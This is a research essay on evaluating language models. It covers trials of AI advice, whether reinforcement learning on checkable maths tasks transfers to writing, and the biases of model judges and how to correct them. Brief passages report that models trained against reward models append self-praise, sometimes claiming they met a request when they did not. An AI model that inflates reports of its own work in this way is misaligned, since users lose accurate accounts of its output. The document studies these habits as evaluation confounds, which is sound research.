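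When the researchers gave the ten scenarios directly to GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Command R+, the models identified the conditions in 94.9% of cases, according to The Express Tribune's *Oxford study shows AI no better than other methods for patients*. Science News' *Real-world medical questions stump AI chatbots* reports that the models recommended the right action over 56% of the time on their own. When people consulted them, it adds, accuracy fell to under 35% for the condition and about 44% for the action. Scimex's *Medical decision-making not improved by AI chatbots* reports that people using the models did no better than a control group that could use any other source, such as an ordinary internet search.

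The researchers found that people often didn't know what information to give the model, that slight changes in wording produced very different answers, and that replies mixed good and bad advice, which people struggled to tell apart. Training that raised the models' accuracy at identifying conditions without a user from 95% to 100% would have fixed little of this. The models had more room to improve at recommending the right action, which they often got wrong even when given the full scenario.

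The participants weren't ill, so the trial measured decisions rather than health. The models were much weaker than 2026 models, and a newer one might prompt users for the missing symptoms. But a test that supplies every relevant symptom at the start can't show whether it would.

The best evidence on outcomes for everyday problems comes from a UK AI Security Institute trial, *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025). The trial randomly assigned 2,302 people to a 20-minute conversation with GPT-4o about either a personal problem (health, career or relationships) or their hobbies. Two to three weeks later, 75.6% of those who discussed a problem said they had followed the model's advice, compared with 59.5% of those who discussed hobbies. More than 60% followed it even when a language model had classed the advice as high-stakes.

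Discussing a problem didn't improve well-being more than discussing hobbies. It left people feeling slightly worse immediately afterwards, but the difference had disappeared by the follow-up. Giving the model personal details raised the share of people who followed its advice from 73.6% to 77.7%. It also slightly improved later well-being compared with impersonal advice, but not compared with the hobby chats.

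People who followed the advice said it had helped. On a five-point scale, they rated its effect on how they felt roughly one point higher than people who hadn't followed it. The gap was the same in the hobby group. A developer who surveyed only people who had sought personal advice would have seen that those who followed it were satisfied and concluded that the advice worked.

The trial doesn't show that the advice was useless. The hobby chats also contained advice, so everyone in the comparison received some, and a general well-being score could miss a specific benefit such as a better-paid job. Participants self-reported whether they followed the advice. *Tailored to you* (2026) cites an experiment in which few people adopted moral advice from an AI when its justification was poor, which suggests that people don't accept everything they read.

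### What agreement with experts establishes

Because outcomes are slow and expensive to measure, developers often rely on expert standards instead. Experts write criteria or grade a sample of replies, and researchers check a language-model judge against those grades. The judge then scores the remaining replies. PRBench uses this approach to test professional tasks.

Luettgau and colleagues built such a judge to catch harmful advice during their trial. Clinicians, career coaches and relationship counsellors wrote rubrics and graded replies from 0 (harmless) to 4 (severely harmful), and the researchers trained a small Llama model on the grades. The model matched the exact grade 70% of the time. A version that only had to separate grades 0 and 1 from grades 3 and 4 was right 96% of the time, compared with 93% for GPT-4o without special training.

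The higher figure comes from a task made easier by leaving out the borderline grade. Cheng and colleagues found a similar limit. Their judge reliably distinguished replies that explicitly endorsed the user's actions from those that explicitly didn't, but not implicit endorsement from neutrality. A judge that has passed a test on clear cases may therefore be of little use for comparing two versions of a model that both give competent advice.

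High agreement on the right kind of cases would show that the judge can stand in for those experts when grading similar text. It wouldn't show that the experts are right about the consequences, or that a reader will understand the advice and act on it. In Luettgau and colleagues' trial, the judge used a rubric that tested for harm. A manual review of the replies it flagged found that only 0.09% of all the model's messages were potentially harmful, but the advice brought no measurable gain in well-being.

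Experts can also respond to the tone of advice. In *When AI Gives Advice* (2025), 210 experts across two studies ranked language models' advice above top-voted Reddit replies, both overall and on effectiveness, warmth and willingness to seek advice again. GPT-4o beat the newer GPT-5 on every measure except sycophancy. GPT-5's advice may have been worse, or the experts may have found it colder. We can't tell from their ratings which model's advice would have left people better off.

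Financial advice allows a more direct estimate of v, because economists have models of how people should save and spend. MIT Sloan's *Half of Americans now ask AI for financial advice* describes research by Taha Choukhmane, which found that following AI advice would move people closer to what those models recommend, although the AI adjusted spending poorly after a change in income. The estimate still assumes that people follow the advice and that the economic model suits their circumstances.

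Circumstances matter even more in medicine, where the same advice can be harmless for one patient and dangerous for another. *How Safe Is ChatGPT Health Advice?* (2026) examined 15,555 real health conversations from four countries in the Global South. About one in five received a high-risk rating when the responses were scored in isolation, and the rate rose with each model from GPT-3.5 to GPT-5.1. Newer models may give more dangerous advice, but people may also bring them more serious problems, or the models may give more specific advice, which carries more risk if it is wrong. Rating the responses alone can't show which explanation is right.

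### No outcome evidence on RLVR

None of these studies tests whether RLVR improves the outcomes of advice. That would require giving people advice from the same model before and after RLVR and comparing what happened to them. Conlon and Schwardmann randomly assigned participants to talk to GPT-4o or GPT-5.2, but those models differ in far more than RLVR, so even a large difference in people's decisions wouldn't show whether RLVR caused it.

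The existing results don't support a confident guess either way. Rewarding correct answers doesn't directly encourage a model to flatter users, and it might train the model to keep a sound recommendation when a user pushes back. But Naveed and Fain's participants disliked an assistant that did this, and people may ignore advice from an assistant they dislike. Mathematics problems also contain all the necessary information, so practice on them may not teach a model to ask a patient about a symptom the patient hasn't mentioned.

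Developers rely on votes partly because the likely effects are small and detecting them takes a large trial. Using a flattering chatbot rather than a neutral one for three weeks changed social satisfaction by 0.20 standard deviations. A trial needs about 390 people per group to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of that size at the usual 5% significance level. Two versions of the same model will probably differ less than two chatbots with opposing instructions, and the trial would need about 6,300 people per group to detect an effect of 0.05 standard deviations.

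## Does training on checkable tasks improve writing and conversation once the confounds are considered?

Training on mathematics alone can greatly raise a model's conversation scores. Yin and colleagues took Qwen3-4B-Base, a small model trained to continue text but not to answer users, and rewarded it only for correct answers to competition problems. Its length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval rose from 4.3% to 29.9%. Training the same base model on chat prompts with a reward model raised the win rate to 61.2%, with almost the same mathematics scores.

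The rise from 4.3% to 29.9% is the evidence for transfer, and the gap between 29.9% and 61.2% suggests how much more direct training on conversation adds. Either difference could come partly from something other than quality.

### Prompts and rewards varied separately

Comparisons between RLVR and training with a reward model usually change the prompts and the reward together, so they can't show which one mattered. Yin and colleagues changed them separately. The prompts were competition mathematics, web questions (mostly about science), or open-ended chat requests, and the reward came from either a verifier or the reward model Skywork-Reward-V2. Each run used about 5,000 prompts, the same learning algorithm and 60 rounds of training. Qwen2-72B-Instruct judged the conversation benchmarks.

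The table gives scores in per cent. MATH500 is a set of mathematics problems and HumanEval a set of programming exercises.

| Prompts | Reward | MATH500 | HumanEval | AlpacaEval, length-controlled | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | – | 71.6 | 58.5 | 4.3 | 26.5 |
| Mathematics | Verifier | 79.8 | 82.9 | 29.9 | 64.2 |
| Mathematics | Reward model | 78.8 | 81.1 | 34.3 | 65.8 |
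| Web questions | Verifier | 77.6 | 84.2 | 35.1 | 65.9 |
| Web questions | Reward model | 78.6 | 78.0 | 47.8 | 73.7 |
| Half mathematics, half chat | Reward model | 78.6 | 81.1 | 54.0 | 76.6 |
| Chat | Reward model | 79.2 | 82.3 | 61.2 | 79.4 |

Every trained model scored between 77.6% and 79.8% on MATH500, including the one trained on chat prompts, only 4.4% of which concerned mathematics or statistics. Their conversation scores varied much more.

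Most of the gap between training on mathematics prompts with a verifier and training on chat prompts with a reward model appears when the prompts change. Replacing the verifier with the reward model on the mathematics prompts adds about 0.20 to the log-odds of winning on AlpacaEval. Replacing the mathematics prompts with chat prompts adds another 1.11. On web questions, which allow more varied answers, changing the reward alone adds 0.53. The study can't measure the effect of chat prompts with a verifier, because chat requests have no reference answers.

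### How much of the first rise is learning to answer in an orderly way?

A base model can lose comparisons for reasons that have little to do with how well it could write. On Arena-Hard, 25.6% of Qwen3-4B-Base's answers reached the limit of 4,096 tokens, although its median answer was 613 tokens. Many of the longest answers had probably started repeating themselves or failed to stop. After training on mathematics with a verifier, 3.2% reached the limit.

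A rough calculation shows how much these unfinished answers could matter. Suppose that all of them lost. If every comparison counted equally, the base model's finished answers must have won 36% of the time. But Arena-Hard gives decisive wins and losses three times the weight of narrow ones. If every unfinished answer lost decisively and no other verdict was decisive, the finished answers won 54%:

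equal weights: 0.265 / 0.744 ≈ 0.36

triple weight for unfinished answers: 0.265 × (3 × 0.256 + 0.744) / 0.744 ≈ 0.54

The mathematics-trained model won 64.2%, up from 26.5%. On these assumptions, learning to finish an answer could account for between a quarter and nearly three quarters of that rise. The estimate is loose because the base model may have failed to finish mainly on prompts it would have lost anyway. It also leaves out other kinds of disordered output. In one coding test, for example, the larger Qwen3-8B-Base wrote line breaks and tabs as literal codes in 239 of 399 programs, which could not be parsed until Yin and colleagues converted the codes.

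The timing of the rise also suggests that much of it came from learning a usable format. After four of the 60 rounds of mathematics training, the MATH500 score had made about half of its total gain, but AlpacaEval was only at 3.0% and HumanEval had fallen from 58.5% to 7.3%. By round 20, AlpacaEval had reached 27.2% and HumanEval 81.1%. Sixteen rounds of mathematics are very unlikely to have taught the model that much programming, so it had probably learned to present programs in a form the test could run. AlpacaEval rose by 24.2 points over those same 16 rounds and by only 2.7 over the remaining 40.

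Some of the improvement in mathematics may also come from tidier output. Yin and colleagues analyzed errors on MATH500 and found that the share of answers with faulty reasoning fell from 26.6% to 19.6% after mathematics training. They take this as evidence of better reasoning, but they counted degenerate outputs, such as endlessly repeated phrases, as reasoning errors. On AIME, a harder competition, the trained model solved 14.3% of problems on a single attempt, and the base model solved 7.7%. With 32 attempts, they solved 38.9% and 33.3%, a proportionally much smaller gap. Training seems to have made the model use its existing abilities more reliably.

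Orderliness may not be the full explanation, however. Training the base model to imitate 5,000 example conversations lowered its scores to 2.6% on AlpacaEval and 12.6% on Arena-Hard. If any practice at answering users were enough, this training should have helped. The training also lowered the MATH500 score to 46.2%, so it may have damaged the model in ways that outweighed any gain in orderliness.

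A better test starts with a model already trained to answer users. Yin and colleagues applied the same mathematics training to Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. Its AlpacaEval score rose only from 20.8% to 23.3% and its Arena-Hard score from 26.0% to 27.2%, differences small enough to be due to chance. But its MATH500 score also rose little, from 43.6% to 46.8%, so there was little mathematical improvement to transfer.

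Readers benefit when a model finishes its answers, so this part of the rise is a real improvement and not a judge's bias. But it is weak evidence that mathematics training improved a model that could already hold a conversation.

### Does the reward model's lead survive the controls?

The model trained on chat with a reward model writes longer answers, with a median of 729 tokens on AlpacaEval against about 440 for the models trained with a verifier. Before length control, it scores 68.8% and the mathematics-trained model scores 30.8%. With length control, the scores are 61.2% and 29.9%, which narrows the gap from about 1.60 to 1.31 in log-odds. On Arena-Hard, the scores are 79.4% and 64.2% before style control for length and Markdown, and 77.0% and 62.8% after it, which narrows the gap from 0.77 to 0.68. By these estimates, length and Markdown explain only a small part of the lead.

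The 61.2% figure is probably somewhat high. Two smaller reward models from the same series produced scores of 54.0% and 53.5%, with slightly higher Arena-Hard scores. The length correction was also unsteady. Between rounds 40 and 60, the chat-trained model's raw AlpacaEval score rose by 10.4 points, but its length-controlled score rose by 16.1. Even the lowest of these scores, 53.5%, is far above the mathematics-trained model's 29.9%.

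The table compares the model trained on mathematics using a verifier with the one trained on chat using a reward model. The second judge, Gemini 3.8 Flash, also ranked the chat-trained model higher.

| Benchmark and judge | Mathematics, verifier | Chat, reward model | Gap in points | Gap in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval, Qwen | 29.9 | 61.2 | 31.3 | 1.31 |
| AlpacaEval, Gemini | 8.9 | 21.9 | 13.0 | 1.05 |
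| Arena-Hard, Qwen | 64.2 | 79.4 | 15.2 | 0.77 |
| Arena-Hard, Gemini | 32.8 | 40.5 | 7.7 | 0.33 |

With Gemini as the judge on AlpacaEval, the gap between the two models shrinks by more than half in percentage points but by only a fifth in log-odds. Gemini scores both models lower against the opponent, GPT-4 Turbo, and the sigmoid is flatter at low scores. Most of the percentage-point drop therefore comes from these lower scores rather than from Gemini rating the two models closer together.

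On Arena-Hard, the gap more than halves in log-odds as well, so Gemini rated the two models much closer together here. It may have rewarded the chat-trained model's style less or been worse at telling these answers apart. A general bonus for Qwen-based models would apply to both and cancel out.

The rise from 4.3% to 29.9% was measured only with the Qwen judge, because Gemini didn't judge the base model. If Gemini had scored the base model 1.47 lower in log-odds than Qwen did, as it did with the mathematics-trained model, the base model would have scored about 1%. The rise would then be about 8 points rather than 26, although the change in log-odds would be the same.

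### What a second judge cannot rule out

Yin and colleagues conclude that the reward model's advantage is not an artifact of the judge. The Gemini results show that the advantage isn't limited to one judge, but the two judges could agree because they share a bias, and the style controls cover only length and Markdown.

Training against a reward model can change a model's other habits. Bhaskar, Ye and Chen (2025), in *Language Models that Think, Chat Better*, trained models against an earlier Skywork reward model and compared their responses before and after. In a Llama model that answered directly, the share of responses containing self-praise, such as a claim to be comprehensive, rose by 11.4 percentage points, and the share ending with an invitation to continue rose by 17.6 points. In a version that reasoned first, these shares rose by 21.7 and 23.2 points.

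*Writing-Zero* (Jia, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar habit in creative writing. Models trained against a reward model often append long explanations of how well they have met the request, even when they haven't. Correcting for length may remove the advantage of the extra words while leaving any advantage the models gain by praising their own work. Yin and colleagues didn't measure these habits, so how much they contributed to the chat-trained model's lead is unknown.

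Training against the reward model may also have steered the model toward responses that the judges favor. Replacing that reward model with the two smaller ones doesn't test this, because all three were trained on the same preference data. Bhaskar and colleagues used a different reward model, ArmoRM, to train a Llama model that had already been trained to answer users. Training against ArmoRM raised the AlpacaEval score only from 26.8% to 30.9%, while training against the Skywork model raised it to 46.7%. On a creative-writing benchmark, ArmoRM lowered the score from 75.2 to 71.2 and Skywork raised it to 84.2. Bhaskar and colleagues consider ArmoRM the weaker reward model. But ArmoRM's ratings could also match the judges' preferences less closely, and we can't tell from those judges' scores which explanation is right.

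Human readers could help settle the question, but Yin and colleagues used none. Bhaskar and colleagues did include a blind human ranking on 50 prompts, in which a model that reasoned before answering beat its non-reasoning counterpart 62% of the time, with a margin of error of about 13 points either way. The two models did not differ in whether they had trained on mathematics, so the comparison doesn't measure the effect of that training.

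*Rubric Curriculum RL* (Motwani, Krishnan and colleagues, 2026) provides stronger human evidence, but on a different question, because the researchers trained Qwen3-4B directly on short fiction rather than on checkable tasks. A frozen copy of the model compared its stories on criteria that the researchers introduced one at a time. Three professional annotators each compared 500 pairs of stories from the trained and original models, shown in random order, and preferred the trained model's story 70.5% of the time. All three agreed on 70.8% of comparisons, compared with about 38% expected if each had independently favoured the trained model 70.5% of the time.

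On a separate writing benchmark, GPT-5.2 preferred the trained model in 69.3% of comparisons, DeepSeek V3.2 in 65.4% and Claude 4.5 Opus in 59.2%. Human readers can therefore also notice a gain from training against a language-model judge. This makes it more plausible that some of the chat-trained model's lead is real. It doesn't measure transfer, because the model was tested on the task it was trained on.

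### The case for real transfer

The best evidence that mathematics training improves writing comes from a paper by Bhaskar and colleagues that reports the opposite. They tested four models trained mainly on mathematics and similar reasoning tasks, and concluded that the models did poorly on chat and creative writing. But they compared these models mostly with ones trained for chat. Three of the four tested models had also learned partly or wholly by imitating a stronger model's reasoning, so their scores are weak evidence about RLVR.

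The fourth model, SimpleRL-Zoo, was trained on mathematics with reinforcement learning, apparently starting from Qwen2.5-7B, whose scores appear elsewhere in the paper. The table compares it with that base model, two versions of the base model that Bhaskar and colleagues trained on chat prompts with a reward model, and the Qwen developer's own chat version.

| Version of Qwen2.5-7B | AlpacaEval | Arena-Hard v2 | WildBench | Creative writing |
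|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 4.5 | 2.0 | −65.8 | 39.1 |
| Mathematics (SimpleRL-Zoo) | 35.4 | 8.5 | 4.9 | 53.2 |
| Chat with reward model, no reasoning | 48.4 | 8.8 | 13.4 | 50.7 |
| Chat with reward model, with reasoning | 54.0 | 10.8 | 22.2 | 54.0 |
| Developer's chat version | 37.1 | 10.0 | 22.2 | 49.8 |

WildBench scores run from −100 to 100, where 0 means about as good as a reference answer from GPT-4. The other measures run from 0 to 100. GPT-4o judged AlpacaEval with length control, and GPT-4.1 judged Arena-Hard v2 with style control. GPT-4.1 also scored the creative-writing benchmark, in which each model writes 96 story chapters.

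The AlpacaEval rise from 4.5% to 35.4% is about 2.45 in log-odds, close to the 2.25 in Yin and colleagues' study. GPT-4o has no known relation to Qwen, so a judge's bias toward models from its own family is unlikely to explain the rise.

The creative-writing scores are harder to attribute to orderliness, because SimpleRL-Zoo was compared with models that can already answer users. It scored 53.2, slightly above the developer's chat version and the chat-trained version that answers directly. If GPT-4.1's scores reflect quality, mathematics training produced fiction about as good as chat training did.

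General-purpose judges agreed with trained annotators only slightly more often than chance when comparing two creative texts without obvious faults. A lead of two or three points, scored by one judge over 96 chapters, may be noise, and different teams trained the models with different data and settings. Both large gains come from Qwen base models, and Bhaskar and colleagues suspect that Qwen2.5's developers had already tuned it towards benchmarks like these. If so, mathematics training may have brought out abilities the models had already gained from that tuning.

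### The case for little transfer

If solving mathematics problems teaches a model to write and converse better, it should also help a model that has already learned to converse. Yin and colleagues tested this by giving their chat-trained model another 60 rounds of training on mathematics with a verifier. Its scores rose slightly on MATH500, from 79.2% to 80.4%, and on Arena-Hard, from 79.4% to 80.2%, but its AlpacaEval score fell from 61.2% to 52.2%.

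Training on mathematics before chat didn't clearly help either. Despite twice as much training in total, the resulting model scored 80.3% on Arena-Hard and 48.8% on AlpacaEval, compared with 79.4% and 61.2% for a model trained only on chat.

More training on checkable tasks doesn't seem to add much. General-Reasoner-4B, also built on Qwen3-4B-Base, was trained on 46 times as many checkable prompts as the model trained on 5,000 mathematics problems, but its scores were almost the same, at 30.3% on AlpacaEval and 65.0% on Arena-Hard. Scores would rise early and then level off like this if the only skill that transferred were answering properly, which a model learns once. But General-Reasoner-4B was also no better on MATH500, at 77.0%, so this is only a weak test of whether further progress in mathematics carries over.

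These experiments also used short answers, with at most 3,072 tokens during training and no separate thinking mode. Long reasoning might transfer differently. *R2-Write* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared models with and without long reasoning on two writing benchmarks and found hardly any difference.

| Comparison | WritingBench | HelloBench | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-A3B, without and with thinking | 78.2 → 79.1 | 79.8 → 80.4 | 24.6 → 73.9 |
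| Qwen3-8B, without and with thinking | 71.2 → 71.8 | 71.9 → 72.2 | 20.9 → 67.3 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 and R1-0528 | 78.8 → 79.0 | 77.4 → 78.0 | 43.9 → 87.5 |

A critic model trained for WritingBench scored the WritingBench responses, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored the HelloBench responses. Liu and colleagues followed the benchmarks' scoring procedures and describe no extra correction for length or style. They had people check the rubric scores used to build the training data, but not these results. The DeepSeek models nearly tied here, whereas the judge in the story study chose R1 over V3 in 19 of 20 pairs, although the model versions differ between the studies.

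A ceiling on WritingBench scores can't explain why ordinary thinking added only 0.6 points. When Liu and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B specifically to reflect on and revise its drafts, its score rose to 83.8. A language-model judge supplied the reward for part of that training, so some of the increase may come from preferences it shares with the benchmark's judge.

The reasoning traces may explain why the gain was so small. On mathematics, the models often checked their work and abandoned approaches that failed, which helped them reach the right answer. On writing tasks, they mostly planned and rarely checked or backtracked. Training on mathematics may therefore teach useful habits that the models don't apply to prose.

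But *R2-Write* tests whether thinking helps at the moment of writing, not whether RLVR has improved the model. The thinking and non-thinking versions of Qwen3-8B have the same weights and differ only in their instructions. If RLVR had made the model's prose better in general, both scores would include the improvement, and the comparison would still show a gain close to zero.

### Gains that the measures may hide

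A judge that often errs can make a clear improvement almost invisible. Suppose that a new model writes the better text in a fraction p of pairs, and that the judge identifies the better text with probability a, whichever model wrote it. The measured win rate is:

measured win rate = a × p + (1 − a) × (1 − p)

General-purpose judges matched trained annotators on 55.5% of English creative pairs. If a new model writes the better text in 65% of comparisons, a judge with that accuracy would give it a win rate of about 52%. With 805 comparisons, the margin of error is more than three points either way, so a developer would see no significant change.

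Shorter answers could also hide a gain in quality. In Yin and colleagues' study, training with a verifier cut the median AlpacaEval answer from 668 tokens to about 440. Judges often give concise answers lower scores, and a length correction doesn't reliably offset this penalty by the right amount. The fall from 61.2% to 52.2% after extra mathematics training might reflect the loss of habits that judges reward, such as self-praise, rather than worse answers. The steady Arena-Hard score fits this explanation, but nobody has tested it by having people read the two models' responses.

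Training on checkable tasks might make advice more accurate in ways that a judge doesn't check. Someone deciding whether to refinance a mortgage benefits from correct arithmetic, but a judge may prefer the warmer answer without checking the calculation. Mathematics training could plausibly help with such advice, since it raised the score of Yin and colleagues' model from 35.7% to 47.8% on Minerva, a set of quantitative science problems.

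The same win rates would appear if training had improved nothing, so the argument for hidden gains needs independent evidence that the answers got better. The existing evidence is mixed. On GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, the model scored 43.4% both before and after mathematics training. With only 198 questions, a change of several points could go unnoticed, but the result gives no sign that the gains on quantitative problems extend to questions that depend more on knowledge, as a lot of everyday advice does.

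## How should a claim of transfer be tested?

A sound test of transfer compares two versions of a model that differ only in the training being tested, and removes other reasons a judge might prefer the new version. Existing studies do only part of this. For example, neither Yin and colleagues nor Bhaskar and colleagues had people compare models with and without mathematics training.

### Train two copies of the same model

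The developer should start from a checkpoint (a saved copy of a model's weights) that already answers users well, and train one copy with RLVR on mathematics and code. Everything else has to stay the same, including the chat data, any reward model and the system prompt. Otherwise the developer can't tell which change improved the writing. This requires at least one training run, and the developer may never release the resulting model.

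If the test starts from a base model, some of the apparent transfer from mathematics would come from the model learning to finish its answers. A chat model can also become tidier with further training. To measure this effect, the developer can train another copy for the same number of steps and reward it only for finishing its answers in the required format.

Chance affects training too, so each version needs several runs with different random seeds. Testing on more prompts can't replace these runs, because every prompt tests the same trained model. The developer should also confirm that the mathematics scores rose. They barely rose for Yin and colleagues' Llama model.

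A test of transfer should use prompts that are new to the model and give separate results for writing and advice. Choosing the prompts and the main measure in advance stops the developer from reporting only the benchmark that happened to improve.

### Hide the source and judge both orders

Judges should see only the final responses, without reasoning traces or model names. This takes almost no effort and prevents a persuasive trace or an authorship label from affecting the verdict.

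Each judge should then compare every pair in both orders, which doubles the number of verdicts but evens out any advantage a text gets from its position. Belem, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *From 'May' to 'Is'*, used a careful version of this to compare how certain two texts sounded. They labelled the texts only "Text A" and "Text B", and when the two orders agreed on the direction but not on its strength, they kept the weaker verdict. A developer should report how often verdicts reversed between orders, because reversals count as ties, and many ties pull a win rate towards 50% and can hide a real gain.

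### Rewrite both responses to the same length and format

A regression can only estimate what would happen if two responses matched in length and format, but rewriting them to match lets judges make that comparison directly. A separate model rewrites each response as plain paragraphs totaling, say, 350 to 400 words, and the judges compare both the original and the rewritten pairs. If the new checkpoint wins 60% of the comparisons in both sets, length and format are unlikely to explain its lead.

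*Conditional Accuracy Profiles* (2026) gives an instruction that can be used to match style. It had GPT-4o polish each response separately, changing only word choice, sentence structure, formality and flow, and keeping every claim, number and conclusion. Matching length is harder, so it helps to ask both checkpoints for the same number of words from the start, which leaves little to cut.

The developer should always rewrite both responses in a comparison. *RATE* (Reber, Richardson and colleagues, 2024) found that a model asked to change one feature of a text, such as its sentiment, also changes others, for example by correcting typing errors. Comparing a rewritten text with the original therefore includes these side effects. *RATE* instead rewrites the text a second time, back to its original sentiment, and compares the two rewritten versions. The side effects cancel on average if they don't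 depend on the direction of the rewrite and if they affect the score independently of the feature under study.

Matched rewriting similarly assumes that the rewriter helps both checkpoints equally. A rewriter that makes clumsy responses fluent will erase a real difference between a clumsy model and a fluent one. A lead that survives rewriting is therefore good evidence of better content, but a lead that disappears could have come from either padding or better prose.

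This problem is worst for fiction, where rhythm and imagery are part of the quality. For stories, it is safer to remove only headings, self-praise and closing offers of help, and to control length through the prompt.

Rewriting can also change what a response means. When Belem and colleagues asked five models to paraphrase scientific findings, 37.5% to 64% of the paraphrases expressed a different degree of certainty. Across their rewriting tasks, most models were 1.5 to 2 times as likely to raise certainty as to lower it. If a rewrite changes "you may be able to withhold rent" to "you can withhold rent", a tenant who follows the advice could be evicted.

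Someone therefore has to compare the claims, recommendations and caveats before and after rewriting, which is most of the work in this step. In *Style Wins, Substance Loses* (2026), two annotators checked 320 pairs of original and rewritten research ideas for whether the substance and apparent quality had stayed the same and whether the differences were mainly stylistic. A developer who discards failed rewrites should report how many were discarded for each checkpoint, because discarding more from one checkpoint than another could bias the comparison.

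*RealMath-Eval* (2026) used the method to test whether untidy presentation caused a judge's grading errors. It took 72 student solutions to mathematics problems that the judge had badly misgraded and rewrote them in a standard format. The judge still badly misgraded 88.9% of them, so untidy presentation was not the main cause of its errors.

### Cross the judges with the model families

Comparing two checkpoints of one model cancels most of a judge's family bias, unless training has moved one checkpoint closer to the style a related judge favours. To detect this, the developer can repeat the experiment in two families, such as Qwen and Llama, and have a Qwen judge, a Llama judge and an unrelated judge assess the checkpoints from both. If each family's gain appears only with its own judge, family bias is the likely explanation.

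Repeating the experiment doubles the number of training runs, so it is the most expensive step for a large model. Judging is cheaper. With 1,000 prompts, three judges, both orders, and both original and rewritten responses, each pair of checkpoints needs 12,000 verdicts. A developer who can't afford a second family should at least use several unrelated judges.

### Can a panel of judges correct itself?

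Some researchers combine several judges in the hope that their biases will cancel. *CoEval* (Apartsin and Aperstein, 2026) scores each model with judges from several companies and can drop any judge from the model's own company. Dropping these judges left every ranking checked unchanged and shifted scores by at most 0.016 on a 0-to-1 scale. This suggests that related judges had little influence there, although each ranking compared only three models.

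The rule is easy to apply, but it misses links that can't be seen from company names. It also gives models from different companies different panels, so a model's score could rise because its panel lacks a harsh judge. Comparing two checkpoints of the same model avoids this problem because both have the same panel.

Apartsin and Aperstein also found that a panel can cancel a preference for length. Among four judges, the correlation between a response's length and its score ranged from −0.177 for GPT-3.5 Turbo to +0.234 for SmolLM2, a very small model. For the panel's average score, it was +0.010, too small to distinguish from zero. The biases cancelled because some judges favoured long responses and others short ones. Soumik's five judges, by contrast, all preferred Markdown, and their average preference was +0.53. Adding more judges with the same preference would leave that average about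 the same.

The evidence that CoEval ranks models correctly comes mostly from questions with exact answers, where its accuracy scores correlated with the truth at 0.86. On summaries, its scores correlated at only 0.23 with an automatic measure of similarity to a reference text.

*UDA* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), short for Unsupervised Debiasing Alignment, adjusts each judge's verdicts instead of only averaging them. It starts with chess-style ratings, which rise or fall after each comparison. A small neural network compares the two responses with each other and with the judge's own response to the same prompt, then adjusts the outcome and how far the ratings move. The researchers train the network, without human verdicts, to bring each judge's ratings closer to the average of all the judges.

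In a test with ten judges on 100 new prompts that people had also judged, UDA reduced the typical spread between the judges' ratings by 63%, from 194 points to 71. It also raised the average correlation between a judge's ratings and the human ones from 0.65 to 0.81. But the plain average of the ten judges' original ratings had a correlation of 0.89. A developer who has already paid for all ten judges may therefore gain more from simple averaging, at least on this test.

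Greater agreement between judges also doesn't guarantee greater accuracy. When Zhang and colleagues removed the information about the judge's own response, the spread between judges fell slightly further, to 66 points, but the correlation with people's ratings dropped to 0.51.

### Why shared biases survive

If most judges favour long responses, UDA pulls the others towards that preference, as Zhang and colleagues acknowledge. CoEval has a similar weakness when it gives more weight to judges that agree with the rest of the panel. This weighting worked well against judges that gave random scores, but when five judges sharing the same error outnumbered four good ones, the recovered ranking reversed.

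Judges from different companies often make the same mistakes. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured this on pairs of responses with a known better one, and estimated how many independent judges a panel is worth:

effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1) × ρ̄)

Here n is the number of judges and ρ̄ is the average correlation between their errors. For GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, this correlation was 0.56, so the three judges were equivalent to about 1.4 independent ones. Five smaller open models, each used with two prompts, gave ten judges with a correlation of 0.21, equivalent to about 3.5 independent ones. The three frontier judges were much more accurate individually, but they shared more of their remaining errors.

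*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) found that nine judges from seven families were worth about two independent votes when judging what one sentence implies about another. Better methods of combining their votes recovered at most 11% of the accuracy lost to shared errors. Neither study tested fiction, where judges' errors could be more or less correlated.

Shared errors also make results look more certain than they are. Up to 28% of the comparisons by Hossain and colleagues were statistically significant when they counted every judge's vote as separate evidence, but not when they counted each pair of responses once. Counting each pair once corrects the margin of error, but detecting a bias that all the judges share requires evidence from outside the panel.

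### Have people rate a random subset

Human readers provide that evidence, and they can reveal differences between judges' and people's preferences that nobody thought to measure. The readers should compare the same kind of pairs as the judges, without knowing which checkpoint wrote which response. The developer must choose these pairs at random, because selecting just those on which the judges disagreed would show only how the judges err on difficult pairs.

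Human ratings cost far more than verdicts from model judges, and they are hard to reuse. *EuroExec* (2026), which tested models on business decisions, notes that another group of evaluators would give different numbers, and that adding newer models later may mean repeating the study. The same readers should therefore compare both checkpoints directly.

Length and formatting can influence human readers too, so some of them should rate the rewritten pairs. Otherwise, correcting the judge to match human ratings may just replace the judge's stylistic bias with the readers' own.

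### Correcting many verdicts with a few human ratings

Prediction-powered inference, which Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in *Science* in 2023, combines a small set of human ratings with a large set of machine predictions. It measures the judge's average error on the pairs that people rated and subtracts that error from the judge's overall result.

Suppose a judge prefers the new checkpoint in 64% of 5,000 pairs. The margin of error is 1.3 points, so the improvement looks certain. The developer then draws another 300 pairs at random from the same pool and has both the judge and people compare them.

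| | People prefer new | People prefer old | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge prefers new | 126 | 69 | 195 (65%) |
| Judge prefers old | 36 | 69 | 105 (35%) |
| Total | 162 (54%) | 138 (46%) | 300 |

On these pairs the judge's win rate is 11 points higher than the people's, so the corrected rate is:

64% + (54% − 65%) = 53%

The margin of error has to include the uncertainty in both the judge's overall rate and the correction. If a preference for the new checkpoint counts as 1 and a preference for the old one as 0, the human verdict minus the judge's is +1, 0 or −1. The square of this difference is 1 on the 105 pairs (35%) where they disagree and 0 on the rest, so the mean square is 0.35. The mean difference is −0.11, so the variance is 0.35 − 0.11², or about 0.338.

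variance of the corrected rate = (0.64 × 0.36) / 5,000 + 0.338 / 300

= 0.000046 + 0.001126 = 0.001172

95% margin = 1.96 × √0.001172 ≈ 0.067

The corrected win rate is 53%, give or take 6.7 points. The range of about 46% to 60% includes 50%, so the study hasn't shown a gain or ruled one out. Almost all of the uncertainty comes from the 300 human-rated pairs, so running the model judge on another 5,000 pairs would barely help.

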